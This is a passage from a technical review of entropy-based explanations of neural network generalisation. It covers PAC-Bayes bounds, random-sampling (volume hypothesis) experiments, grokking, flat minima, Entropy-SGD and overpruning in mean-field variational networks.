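Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first non-vacuous error bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They suspected that SGD finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large volume of solutions that are nearly as good. If so, a wide weight distribution around the trained network should fit the data well and have a moderate KL divergence from the prior.

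Dziugaite and Roy (2017) turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0–4 against 5–9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images. They put an independent Gaussian on every weight, centred on its trained value, then adjusted the centres and widths with another 200,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound on the error. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the network's random starting weights, which do not depend on the data, so a weight that training barely moved adds little to the KL divergence. They chose the best prior variance from a grid fixed in advance, and accounting for that choice made the bound slightly larger.

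| Network | Weights | Test error after SGD | Training error of drawn networks | Test error of drawn networks | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| Two layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| One layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | vacuous |

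Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 0.161 is nearly five times the actual error of the sampled networks, but it is well below the 0.5 error rate of random guessing, and they computed it without any test images. They used a sharper inequality than the square-root bound, which would have given about 0.24.

In the smallest network, the KL divergence is 0.011 nats per weight. If every weight had the same mean under q as under the prior, that would correspond to a standard deviation only 10% smaller than the prior's. So the weights could be nearly as spread out as under the prior and still classify the training images with 97% accuracy.

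The row for random labels is a useful check. When the labels had nothing to do with the images, fitting them required a KL divergence from the prior about 40 times as large as for the true labels, and the bound correctly gave no guarantee. The optimisation still didn't reach the best solution. Dziugaite and Roy point out that ideally the training error would have risen to nearly 50% and the KL divergence fallen to almost zero.

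### Learning the prior from part of the data

Later bounds are much tighter, mostly because of better priors. A researcher can train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on the trained weights and compute the bound on the rest. The bound is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used to compute it. Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2018 that Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks high local entropy, in effect tunes the prior on the same examples used to compute the bound, which makes the bound invalid.

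Bazinet and colleagues centred their prior on a network trained on part of the training set, 20% for MNIST and 60–70% for CIFAR-10. To bound the error of a single, ordinary network, they bounded the error of a more convenient one and added an upper limit on how often the two disagree, which they estimated from unlabelled images. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use no weight distribution in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They retrain the network with a fifth of the data left out and classify each left-out image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound adds together the error of this nearest-neighbour rule, how often it disagrees with the retrained network, and how often the retrained network disagrees with the original.

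| Source and method | What the bound covers | MNIST bound (test error) | CIFAR-10 bound (test error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Average over networks drawn from q | 2.28% (0.82%) | 14.04% (11.33%) |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes plus disagreement | One ordinary network | 4.83% (0.50%) | 28.13% (5.84%) |
| Bazinet and colleagues, network trained on a random subset plus disagreement | One ordinary network | 1.79% (0.50%) | 17.36% (5.84%) |
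| Göring and colleagues, nearest neighbours | One ordinary network | 2.6% (0.6%) | 12.4% (4.3%) |

The KL divergences for the first row were 4.68 nats on MNIST and 1.62 nats on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, so a total divergence of 1.62 nats means its weight distribution barely moved from the prior. Almost all of the learning came from the first part of the data, and the rest served mainly as a test set.

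Bounds are weaker when the prior is chosen without data. For multi-class classification, the lowest bounds on test error that Göring and colleagues list are 11.6% on MNIST and about 58% on CIFAR-10. Both come from Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who used a prior that favours networks that compress into a short file.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) doubt that such results explain much. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, they prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the tightest value any q can reach depends only on how the prior distributes its probability over levels of training error.

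They illustrate this with two classifiers and 500 examples. One classifier makes no mistakes, the other is wrong half the time, and the prior gives each a probability of 0.5. At T = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the Gibbs distribution puts nearly all its probability on the perfect classifier. Its KL divergence from the prior is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and the resulting error bound is 0.062. A prior that puts all its probability on a single classifier with an error of 0.1 has a lower average error, 0.1 against 0.25, but a worse bound of 0.155. A prior can therefore give a better bound by putting some probability on very good networks, even if its average error is higher.

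Suppose q is the prior restricted to networks whose training error is below some threshold. Its KL divergence from the prior is then minus the logarithm of the prior probability of those networks. If the prior is uniform over a region of volume V, this divergence equals log V minus the Boltzmann entropy of those networks, which is the logarithm of the volume they occupy. A larger volume therefore gives a tighter bound.

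A tight bound needs a considerable volume of low-error weights. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that the prior must give a probability of at least about 5 × 10⁻¹² to networks with training errors below 1.65% for Catoni's bound to guarantee a 1.5% error on 60,000 examples. By comparison, guessing every MNIST label at random would reach that training error with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a prior that already sorted the images perfectly into 20 groups, and guessed only which digit each group showed, would reach it with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

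So a tight bound needs a prior that already favours good networks, and the bound doesn't show where such a prior comes from. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also looked at 14 published results with learned priors. In 13 of them, using the second part of the data as an ordinary test set would have given a tighter guarantee than PAC-Bayes did.

### Average error and single networks

The PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of networks drawn from q, but most people deploy one network or average the predictions of several. The bound is easier to apply to averaged predictions. If the loss is convex, as the negative log-likelihood is, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the networks' average loss. For example, three networks that give the true answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 have an average loss of 0.51 nats, but their averaged prediction of 0.70 has a loss of only 0.36.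 For classification error, a majority vote is wrong at most twice as often as the networks are on average.

The error of a single network drawn from q is harder to bound than the average error over q. Catoni proved a bound for the single network in 2007, which *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) discusses. The bound holds with high probability over both the training set and the draw, and Catoni applied it to a Gibbs distribution. But it doesn't apply to the network at the centre of q, which is the one people usually keep. In Bazinet and colleagues' results, the bound for one ordinary network was twice the bound for the average over q on both data sets.

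Göring and colleagues suggest why bounds that rely on noisy weights are often loose. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour rule applied to its last hidden layer still got 84%. The final layer, which turns features into labels, was the most fragile. A PAC-Bayes bound has to keep the noise small enough for that layer, even if the features would tolerate more.

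### Entropy relative to what?

The bound uses KL(q‖p₀), which depends only partly on H(q). Widening the weight distribution beyond the prior raises both, so in the invented example, increasing s from 1 to 3 raises the allowance from 0.009 to 0.49. If training shifts each of the 10,000 weights by one prior standard deviation while s stays at 1, the entropy doesn't change, but the KL divergence rises by 5,000 nats and the allowance is 0.20 again.

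With a uniform prior, more entropy always means a tighter bound, but the bound is usually still too loose to be useful. Suppose a million weights each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a uniform prior between −10 and 10. The KL divergence is about 3.9 million nats, and the allowance for 60,000 examples is 5.7. Doubling every standard deviation lowers the allowance to 5.2, so the bound still guarantees nothing. Methods such as MaxWEnt, which reward raw entropy over an extremely wide range, are in roughly this position. The theory supports their aim of increasing entropy, but it doesn't guarantee that the networks they produce will generalise.

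### A tighter bound with a worse network

Tightening an upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily lower the error. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the 600-unit network had a test error of 1.8% after ordinary training, but networks drawn from the wider weight distribution they used to tighten the bound had a test error of 3.4%. The ranking of the architectures by bound was also wrong. The network with 2.4 million weights had a looser bound than the one with 471,000 (0.223 against 0.161), although its test error after SGD was lower (1.5% against 1.8%).

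A valid bound is therefore compatible with several explanations of why a network generalises. High entropy near the solution may cause good generalisation, or both may result from something else, such as a simple relationship between images and labels that many different weight settings can capture. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that deliberately changes one factor.

Göring and colleagues ran such an experiment on their own candidate, the tendency of images from the same class to lie close together in the hidden layers. They trained six-layer networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a penalty that pushes images of the same class apart. With all four activation functions they tried, training accuracy still reached nearly 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% of random guessing. The penalty may have changed other properties of the networks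 too, including the volume of good weights around them, so the result doesn't rule out a role for entropy. But it does show that networks of the same size, trained on the same images, can fit the training data perfectly and generalise to almost any degree.

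## Do high-entropy regions of weight space generalise better in experiments?

Yang and colleagues (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, April 2026) tested whether large volumes of good weights go with good generalisation by measuring those volumes for four small tasks. Among networks with the same training loss, those that fill most of the weight space generally did better on new data than those SGD finds. Other groups have used a cruder test, drawing random weights until a network fits its training data. These networks generalise far better than chance, but in most tests worse than trained ones.

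### Mapping volumes with a random walk

The Boltzmann entropy S is here the log volume of networks with a given training loss and test accuracy. Drawing random weights and counting is not a practical way to estimate it, because the volumes of interest are far too small. A ten-class network that guesses at random has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of labelling 30 training images correctly.

The physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau published a way round this in 2001. Their algorithm walks at random through the possible states and steers away from places it has already visited often. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use it on networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, where volume is simply a count of networks:

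1. Divide the ranges of training and test accuracy into bins, and set the estimate of S to zero in every bin.
2. Flip a few weights at random and find the bin of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability exp(S_old − S_new), or with certainty if that number is above 1.
4. Add a small amount, at first 1 nat, to S in the bin where the walk now stands.
5. When the least-visited bin has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, halve the amount and start counting visits afresh.
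6. Stop when the amount is negligible. Pakman and colleagues stopped at 2⁻¹⁷ nats.

Suppose bin A holds a million networks, bin B holds one, and each step proposes one of them at random. A plain random walk would spend about a millionth of its time in B. But once the estimate for A is 13.8 nats (the natural log of a million) above the estimate for B, the walk accepts only one in a million proposed moves from B to A. It then spends equal time in both bins, and the estimates stop drifting apart. The final estimate S therefore equals the true log volume, up to a constant shared by all bins.

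Yang and colleagues' networks had ordinary continuous weights, so they used a version of the method from molecular simulation, which treats each weight as a particle with a position and a velocity. A force calculated from the current entropy estimate pushes the weights away from combinations of loss and accuracy they have already visited, while friction and random kicks keep the particles at a constant temperature. Calculating the force requires a slope, but test accuracy changes in jumps, so they replaced accuracy with a smooth approximation.

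The walk requires the test answers to place each network in its bin, so it can map the landscape but can't be used to train a network for real use.

### Four small tasks

The smallest network that Yang and colleagues mapped had 116 weights and learned from 40 points. Two other tasks were predicting house prices and recognising handwritten digits from 250 MNIST images. The last task used a language model for polymers, and they sampled only its final part, the regression head, which turns the model's internal representation of a polymer into a predicted number.

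For each training loss, they found the test accuracy (or test loss, in the regression tasks) with the highest entropy. A network drawn at random from all those with that training loss would almost certainly score close to this value, since an entropy difference of only 20 nats means that one kind of network is 500 million times as common as another. They then compared this value with the test score of a network trained with SGD to the same training loss. They matched the training loss because a better test score could otherwise reflect a better fit to the training data.

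The most common networks usually generalise better than the SGD-trained ones, which Yang and colleagues call the "high-entropy advantage". Zhang reached a similar conclusion in 2022 for a small network on a spiral data set.

The advantage of high-entropy regions shrank as the networks got wider. In a regression task with spiral-shaped data, the advantage over the optimiser Adam vanished at a width of 1,000 neurons. Practical networks are often at least that wide, so this is probably the most important limit on the result.

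The measurements also depend on the range allowed for the weights. Yang and colleagues kept every weight within an interval of length 4/√m centred on zero, where m is the network's width. The weights therefore lie between −0.2 and 0.2 for m = 100, and between about −0.063 and 0.063 for m = 1,000. A weight drawn uniformly from this interval has variance 4/(3m), and each neuron sums m weighted inputs, so its typical total input stays about the same size at every width. This makes networks of different widths comparable. But "most of weight space" here means most of the space within these limits, and different limits would give different typical networks.

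### Drawing networks until one fits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the idea without calculating entropy. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and keeps only the networks that label all the training examples correctly. These networks are a uniform sample of the weights in that range that fit the data. If they generalise as well as networks trained by gradient descent, then gradient descent explains little of the generalisation. Chiang and colleagues called the alternative explanation the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well occupy more volume than those that generalise badly.

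The method is practical only for tiny problems. With two classes, random guesses get 16 labels right on average once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels right once in about 4 billion. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and LeNet, an image network with more than 10,000 weights. They showed that this network could fit every training image and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet the randomly drawn networks did about as well as those trained with SGD.

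This match held when Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights, sorted the networks into bins by training loss, and compared guess-and-check networks with SGD-trained ones within each bin. They noted that without the bins SGD would do much better, since guess and check mostly finds networks with higher losses. So the experiment supported only the claim that random and trained networks with the same normalised loss generalise alike.

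Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that even this claim depended on a poor initialisation for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, like those of the random networks. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once every training image is classified correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish and training more or less stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and drew 2,000 more by guess and check.

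| How the networks were found | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the starting weights makes a large difference to SGD but none to random sampling, because multiplying a whole layer of a ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change which class it predicts. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random sampling, which already fitted all the training images, and further training improved the test accuracy in almost every case. If the best networks made up most of the volume, random sampling would have found them already.

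Still, 82.8% accuracy from 16 images is well above the 50% expected by chance. The typical network that fits the data has learned something about the digits, even though it was not selected for generalisation.

### Why a random network learns anything

One explanation is that simple functions take up more room in weight space than complicated ones. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that typical networks that fit the data generalise if a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels. If a few neurons are enough for the task, the remaining weights of a large network can vary widely, so many weight settings compute the same simple function.

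A rough calculation shows how this leads to generalisation. Suppose one random network in a million computes the right function, so that guess and check needs at most about a million draws. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits n random training examples with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for n = 200. Even if a million draws were all this inaccurate, we would expect fewer than one run in a thousand to include a network that fits all 200 examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, which is the same quantity as the KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound. If the right function were so complicated that only one network in 10¹⁰⁰ computed it, 200 examples would not be enough.

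In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated how often SGD arrives at a particular function, meaning a set of answers on the test inputs, and compared this with the function's probability under the Bayesian posterior, given zero training error. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and both were concentrated on a tiny fraction of the possible functions. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias towards functions that generalise, though it adds second-order differences. Their posterior estimates rely on an approximation that holds for infinitely wide networks, so the agreement is less certain for ordinary ones.

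A strong correlation over probabilities that span many orders of magnitude is compatible with Peleg and Hein's 13-point gap, because two methods can both avoid nearly all the bad functions and still differ considerably in which of the better ones they pick.

### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the results might differ because of the amount of data, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used more. They ran the Wang–Landau walk on three image networks with 75,958 to 151,862 binary weights, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They included all ten classes, which would have made guess and check impractical. The runs with 300 and 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours each.

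They measure random sampling by the test accuracy at which networks that fit the training data perfectly are most common. The table below compares random sampling with gradient descent on the full training set for their smallest network. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Data set | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Error ratio |
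|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Random sampling did worse than gradient training in all 18 combinations of network, data set and training size. The gap in percentage points mostly narrowed with more data, although for the deeper network on MNIST it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues read the narrowing as evidence that volume matters more as data accumulate. The error ratios support this less clearly, because on MNIST random sampling went from making 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent to making 2.2 times as many, though on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell. With at most 600 images, it's hard to say which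 trend would continue.

In these experiments, the volume of weight space that fits the training data also became more sharply peaked around one test accuracy as the data set grew. With enough data, nearly all the networks that fit had almost the same test accuracy, so the accuracy of one drawn at random was a good estimate for the rest.

The amount of data doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Yang and colleagues, though. Their typical high-entropy network generalised about as well as SGD after training on 250 MNIST images, but Pakman and colleagues' random networks trailed by 6.5 to 16.6 points with 300 images. The number of weights could be another reason. The advantage that Yang and colleagues found is strongest in narrow networks, and their smallest had about three weights per training point, whereas the smallest binary network had about 250 for each of its 300 images. Binary weights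 may also be harder or easier to train than continuous ones. Nobody seems to have settled the question by running both methods on the same network.

Results on network size are a mess.

| Work | Setting | Random networks when wider | Random networks when deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Two classes, up to 32 images, equal normalised loss | Better | No result |
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes, up to 32 images | About the same | Worse |
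| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes, up to 600 images, binary weights | Slightly better in five of six settings | Better in three settings, worse in three |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation, by proof | Worse | Better |

The last row comes from *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025), which studied a simple model that learns a matrix as a product of other matrices. For wide versions of this model, guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent. Peleg and Hein traced Chiang and colleagues' improvement with width to how they normalised the loss. The improvement reversed under another normalisation, based on how sharply the output responds to the input.

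The results for trained networks are more consistent. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD generalises better as width increases, while random sampling doesn't, and the probability that a random network fits the data stays the same. So volume alone can't explain why gradient training benefits from extra width. This benefit would also explain why the high-entropy advantage Yang and colleagues found disappeared in their widest network, where the trained network used for comparison had improved.

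### Grokking as slow relaxation

In grokking, which occurs in some small tasks, a network reaches nearly perfect training accuracy while still failing on new examples, then, long afterwards, its test accuracy suddenly climbs to nearly 100%. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) mapped the entropy of networks that grok. The group overlaps with Yang and colleagues and uses the same simulation method.

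A one-layer Transformer was trained to do arithmetic modulo 67, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 66. The training set was half of the 67² = 4,489 pairs of inputs x and y. With AdamW, the network grokked the rules x + y and x² + y. It never learned a third rule, x³ + xy² + y.

For the two rules that the network could learn, the entropy map showed a large gap between AdamW's path and the most common networks at the same low training loss. AdamW first reached networks that memorised the training pairs, whereas the most common networks generalised. Entropy never dipped along the route from memorising to generalising, so the route had no bottleneck.

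Zhang and colleagues compare this to glass. If a liquid cools quickly, its molecules have no time to form a crystal and get stuck in a disordered state that relaxes extremely slowly. In the analogy, the training loss is the energy, and rapid descent to a low loss is the quick cooling. Gradients are tiny once the loss is near zero, so the weights drift only slowly towards the larger volume of networks that generalise. Zhang and colleagues use the missing dip to argue against an earlier theory that grokking resembles freezing, where a system has to cross a barrier between two stable states.

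The argument about barriers is weaker than it looks because the map has only two coordinates, training loss and test accuracy. Two networks with the same loss and accuracy may lie in separate parts of weight space, so a path that looks open on the map could still be blocked in the full space of hundreds of thousands of weights.

When the length of the weight vector was held at 30, which is known to prevent most grokking, AdamW stayed close to the maximum-entropy curve, and the high-entropy networks kept only a small advantage. On the rule that the network couldn't learn, the highest-entropy networks failed too, and even the best region on the map reached a test accuracy of only about 20%, against 1.5% for guessing. High entropy favours the kind of solution that the architecture can express in the most ways, which for this rule wasn't the correct one.

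Zhang and colleagues also built an optimiser, WanD, that runs the same kind of walk using only the training loss. On modular addition it generalised after about 2,000 steps, as AdamW did, but test accuracy no longer lagged far behind training accuracy. The weight norm grew to about 175, so generalising on this task doesn't require a small norm. WanD adds random noise as well as an entropy force, and either could be responsible for these results. WanD is sensitive to its settings, becomes unstable near the point where the network generalises, and has only been tested on arithmetic.

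### Flat minima

An optimiser for ordinary use can't spend thousands of GPU hours mapping weight space, but it can search for weights surrounded by a large volume of other weights that also perform well. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed a method for doing this in the 1990s, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and developed it further in their 1997 article *Flat Minima*.

"Flat Minima" defines an acceptable minimum as any weight vector whose training error is below a fixed tolerance. Each acceptable minimum has a box around it, with sides parallel to the weight axes. Half the length of side k, Δ_k, is how far weight k can move, even when all the other weights move too, before the error exceeds the tolerance. With W weights, the volume of the box is 2^W times the product of all the Δ_k. The training algorithm searches for the acceptable minimum with the largest box.

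The logarithm of the box's volume is a constant plus Σ log Δ_k, which is the weight entropy of a uniform distribution over the box. Flat minimum search is therefore maximum entropy with independent uniform weights, 30 years before MaxWEnt. Unlike MaxWEnt, it also moves the centre of the box to where the widths can be large.

Finding the exact box would take too much work, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber approximate it with two conditions. Moving the weights within the box must change the network's outputs only slightly, and every weight must contribute equally to that change. In a linear model, the second condition makes the box's width along each weight inversely proportional to the size of that weight's input, as in the two-weight regression. The calculation needs second derivatives of the outputs, but their method obtains these with about the same order of computation as ordinary training.

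Hochreiter and Schmidhuber justified their preference for flat minima by message length, as in Hinton and van Camp's work. They saw it as an advantage that they didn't have to choose a prior explicitly, though measuring a box in weight space in raw weight units amounts to choosing a uniform one. On a noisy classification problem, their networks kept one useful hidden unit and stopped changing, while ordinary networks went on to fit the mislabelled points. Their method also beat ordinary training, weight decay and a pruning method at forecasting the German stock index. The networks and data sets were small, and a stock-market test would be weak evidence today.

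Later research supports the link between flat minima and better generalisation more strongly than it supports any one measure of flatness. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe the link as fairly robust despite counterexamples, some of which rescale the weights without changing the function. According to LMU Munich's *Paper Deep Dive* (2026), Matveev, Fojtík and colleagues found that neither flatness nor a small weight norm alone explains generalisation, and that the best results balance the two.

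Local volume also differs from total volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that the volume hypothesis could be true even if every good minimum were small, as long as there were enough of them. An optimiser that uses only local volume would not detect their combined volume.

### Entropy-SGD

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2017), in *Entropy-SGD*, replaced the box with a soft boundary. They define the local entropy at weights w as

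F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′)/T − (γ/2)|w′ − w|²) dw′

The integral adds up the volume around w, counting a point w′ less if its loss is high or it is far from w. The parameter γ sets how quickly the count falls with distance. The networks were trained to maximise F, with T = 1.

An example with a single weight shows how Entropy-SGD favours wide valleys. If the loss is a·u² around a minimum at u = 0, then with T = 1 the local entropy at the minimum is ½ log(2π/(2a + γ)). For γ = 1, a wide valley with a = 1 has 2.1 nats more local entropy than a sharp one with a = 100, so Entropy-SGD would favour the wide valley even if its lowest loss were 2 units higher. For γ = 1,000, the difference shrinks to 0.09 nats, because the local entropy then depends almost entirely on the loss very close to the minimum.

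Nobody can compute the integral for a real network, but its gradient is simple. Differentiating with respect to w brings down a factor of γ(w′ − w), which leaves

∇F(w) = γ(⟨w′⟩ − w)

where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of w′ under the distribution inside the integral, that is, a Gibbs distribution tied to w by a spring. To raise the local entropy, move w towards the average of the good weights nearby. If the valley is steep on one side and gentle on the other, the average lies on the gentle side.

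The algorithm estimates that average with an inner loop:

1. Make a copy w′ of the current weights.
2. Take a gradient step on w′ using a random batch of examples, add a pull of strength γ back towards w, and add a little Gaussian noise.
3. Update a running average μ of the copies.
4. Repeat the last two steps, typically 20 times.
5. Move the real weights w some way towards μ, then start again.

The noisy gradient steps are stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a standard way to draw approximate samples from a Gibbs distribution. Chaudhari and colleagues slowly increased γ during training, so that the search covered a wide region around the current weights at first and a narrow one by the end.

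Each outer step of Entropy-SGD needs about 20 gradient calculations, so a fair comparison has to count them. On that basis, Entropy-SGD matched standard training on images and did slightly better on text. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a test error of 7.8% with Entropy-SGD and 7.7% with standard training. On a standard text-prediction benchmark, Entropy-SGD reached a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, where lower is better) of 77.7, compared with 78.6, and needed about half as many passes through the data. Seeking local entropy clearly didn't hurt these networks, but the results give little sign that it improves generalisation over well-tuned SGD.

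The noise added in the inner loop was also tiny, with a temperature of roughly 10⁻⁸, about two thousand times lower than the Bayesian temperature of 1/n for CIFAR-10. Most of the randomness therefore probably came from the choice of batches, and the inner loop resembled a short run of ordinary SGD whose weights were then averaged. Any benefit may come as much from the averaging as from entropy.

### A prior that follows the data

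Dziugaite and Roy (2018) showed that local entropy has an exact meaning in PAC-Bayes theory, and that this meaning exposes a problem. The smallest value that E[L] + T·KL(q‖p₀) can take, over all weight distributions q, is

−T log ∫ p₀(w′) exp(−L(w′)/T) dw′

If the prior p₀ is a Gaussian centred on w, with variance 1/γ for each weight, the integral is the one in the local entropy multiplied by a constant. So when Entropy-SGD moves w to raise F(w), it moves the centre of the prior to minimise Catoni's bound.

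Entropy-SGD optimises the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound on the training data, but the bound requires a prior that does not depend on those data. High local entropy at the end of training therefore does not guarantee good performance on new data. Dziugaite and Roy tested this with random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. Available implementations of Entropy-SGD quickly reached zero training error on them, as did networks drawn from the Gibbs distribution around the solution, so the method does not reliably avoid overfitting.

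Their correction keeps the data-dependent prior but limits how much it can depend on any one example. They add noise to the outer steps as well as the inner ones, giving Entropy-SGLD. The centre w is then a random draw that favours high local entropy. If the noise is strong enough, replacing one training example changes the probability of any particular centre by only a small factor. This property is called differential privacy. PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid for a differentially private prior, with an extra penalty that grows as the privacy gets weaker.

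On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the corrected bounds were non-vacuous and the test errors fell within them. Dziugaite and Roy had to assume that the noisy outer loop had run long enough to reach its target distribution, which they couldn't verify for a neural network. The settings that gave fairly tight bounds still fitted the true labels, but their accuracy was below the best available at the time.

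## How much entropy can a network take before it stops fitting?

At temperature T, each direction in weight space that the data constrain adds about T/2 to the average training loss. This is tiny at the Bayesian temperature of 1/n, but it adds up in large networks. With a million such directions and n = 50,000 training examples, the total is 1,000,000/(2 × 50,000) = 10 nats per example. A classifier that ignores the image and gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of only 2.3 nats. So if the data constrained every direction in a large network's weight space, a typical sample from the Bayesian posterior would do far worse than guessing.

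### Why independent weights cost so much

Real networks avoid most of this excess loss because the data can't determine that many directions. In a model that is linear in its weights and has one output, 50,000 examples fix at most 50,000 directions, which caps the excess loss at half a nat. A prior reduces it further by limiting how far the weights can spread along weakly determined directions. If the prior and the data constrain a direction equally, that direction adds T/4 to the loss instead of T/2. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss of a trained network also tends to curve sharply in only a few directions and to be nearly flat in the rest. If 10,000 directions are sharp, the excess loss is 0.1 nats, which most people could accept.

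Most flat directions are combinations of weights. In an extreme case, a million weights all multiply the same input, so only their sum affects the output. The data determine one direction and leave 999,999 free. The Gibbs distribution lets the weights vary widely as long as their changes cancel, and its excess loss is T/2, or 0.00001 nats.

If every weight is an independent Gaussian, the changes don't cancel. With a flat prior, the best width for each weight again adds T/2 to the average loss. This holds for every weight that affects the output, however few directions the data determine, so the million weights again add 10 nats in total.

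With a proper prior, the distribution that minimises the free energy avoids the 10 nats by staying close to the prior, where the KL divergence is almost zero, and so largely fails to fit the data. Odgers and colleagues show this with a linear regression whose inputs all have equal features, as in the example above. Suppose the data should reduce the variance of a typical prediction from 1 to 0.01. With two weights, the best independent Gaussian reduces it to 0.02. With 1,024 weights, the variance falls only to 0.91, so the predictions are hardly more certain than before training.

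Mean-field Gaussians are too narrow over the weights themselves, as textbooks usually warn, and in their predictions for inputs that point in random directions. But Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression, with the same Gaussian prior on every weight, the predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is never lower for the mean-field Gaussian than for the exact posterior, so the excess entropy is in the directions where it worsens the fit.

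### Pruned units and ignored data

Hinton and van Camp's 1993 network, whose training favoured giving the mean answer for every molecule, was an early case of this kind of underfitting. Trippe and Turner (2018) studied the inside of such a network in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to predict Boston house prices, giving each weight its own learned mean and width. During training, the variational free energy kept falling, but the NLL on the training data fell and then rose.

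By the end, 39 of the 50 units did nothing. Each had an outgoing weight that was almost certainly zero, and its incoming weights had returned to the prior. This arrangement lowers the free energy. With a prior of standard deviation 1, fixing one outgoing weight near zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4 nats. The 13 incoming weights then no longer affect the output, so they can be as wide as the prior. If each had a standard deviation of 0.1 before, widening them reduces the free energy by about 13 × 1.8 = 23 nats.

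To check whether the optimiser was at fault, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network with weights drawn from the prior and started the means at the true weights. Training still pruned many units, though fewer with 100 data points than with 5. With so little data, a Bayesian should be unsure about most outgoing weights, not confident that they are zero.

They also compared three families of weight distribution on six small regression tasks. Each family in the table contains the one to its left. The figures are test NLLs, so lower is better.

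| Data set | One fixed noise level | Learned widths | Learned widths and correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.89 |
| Concrete | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Energy | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Power | 2.78 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Wine | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Yacht | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.26 |

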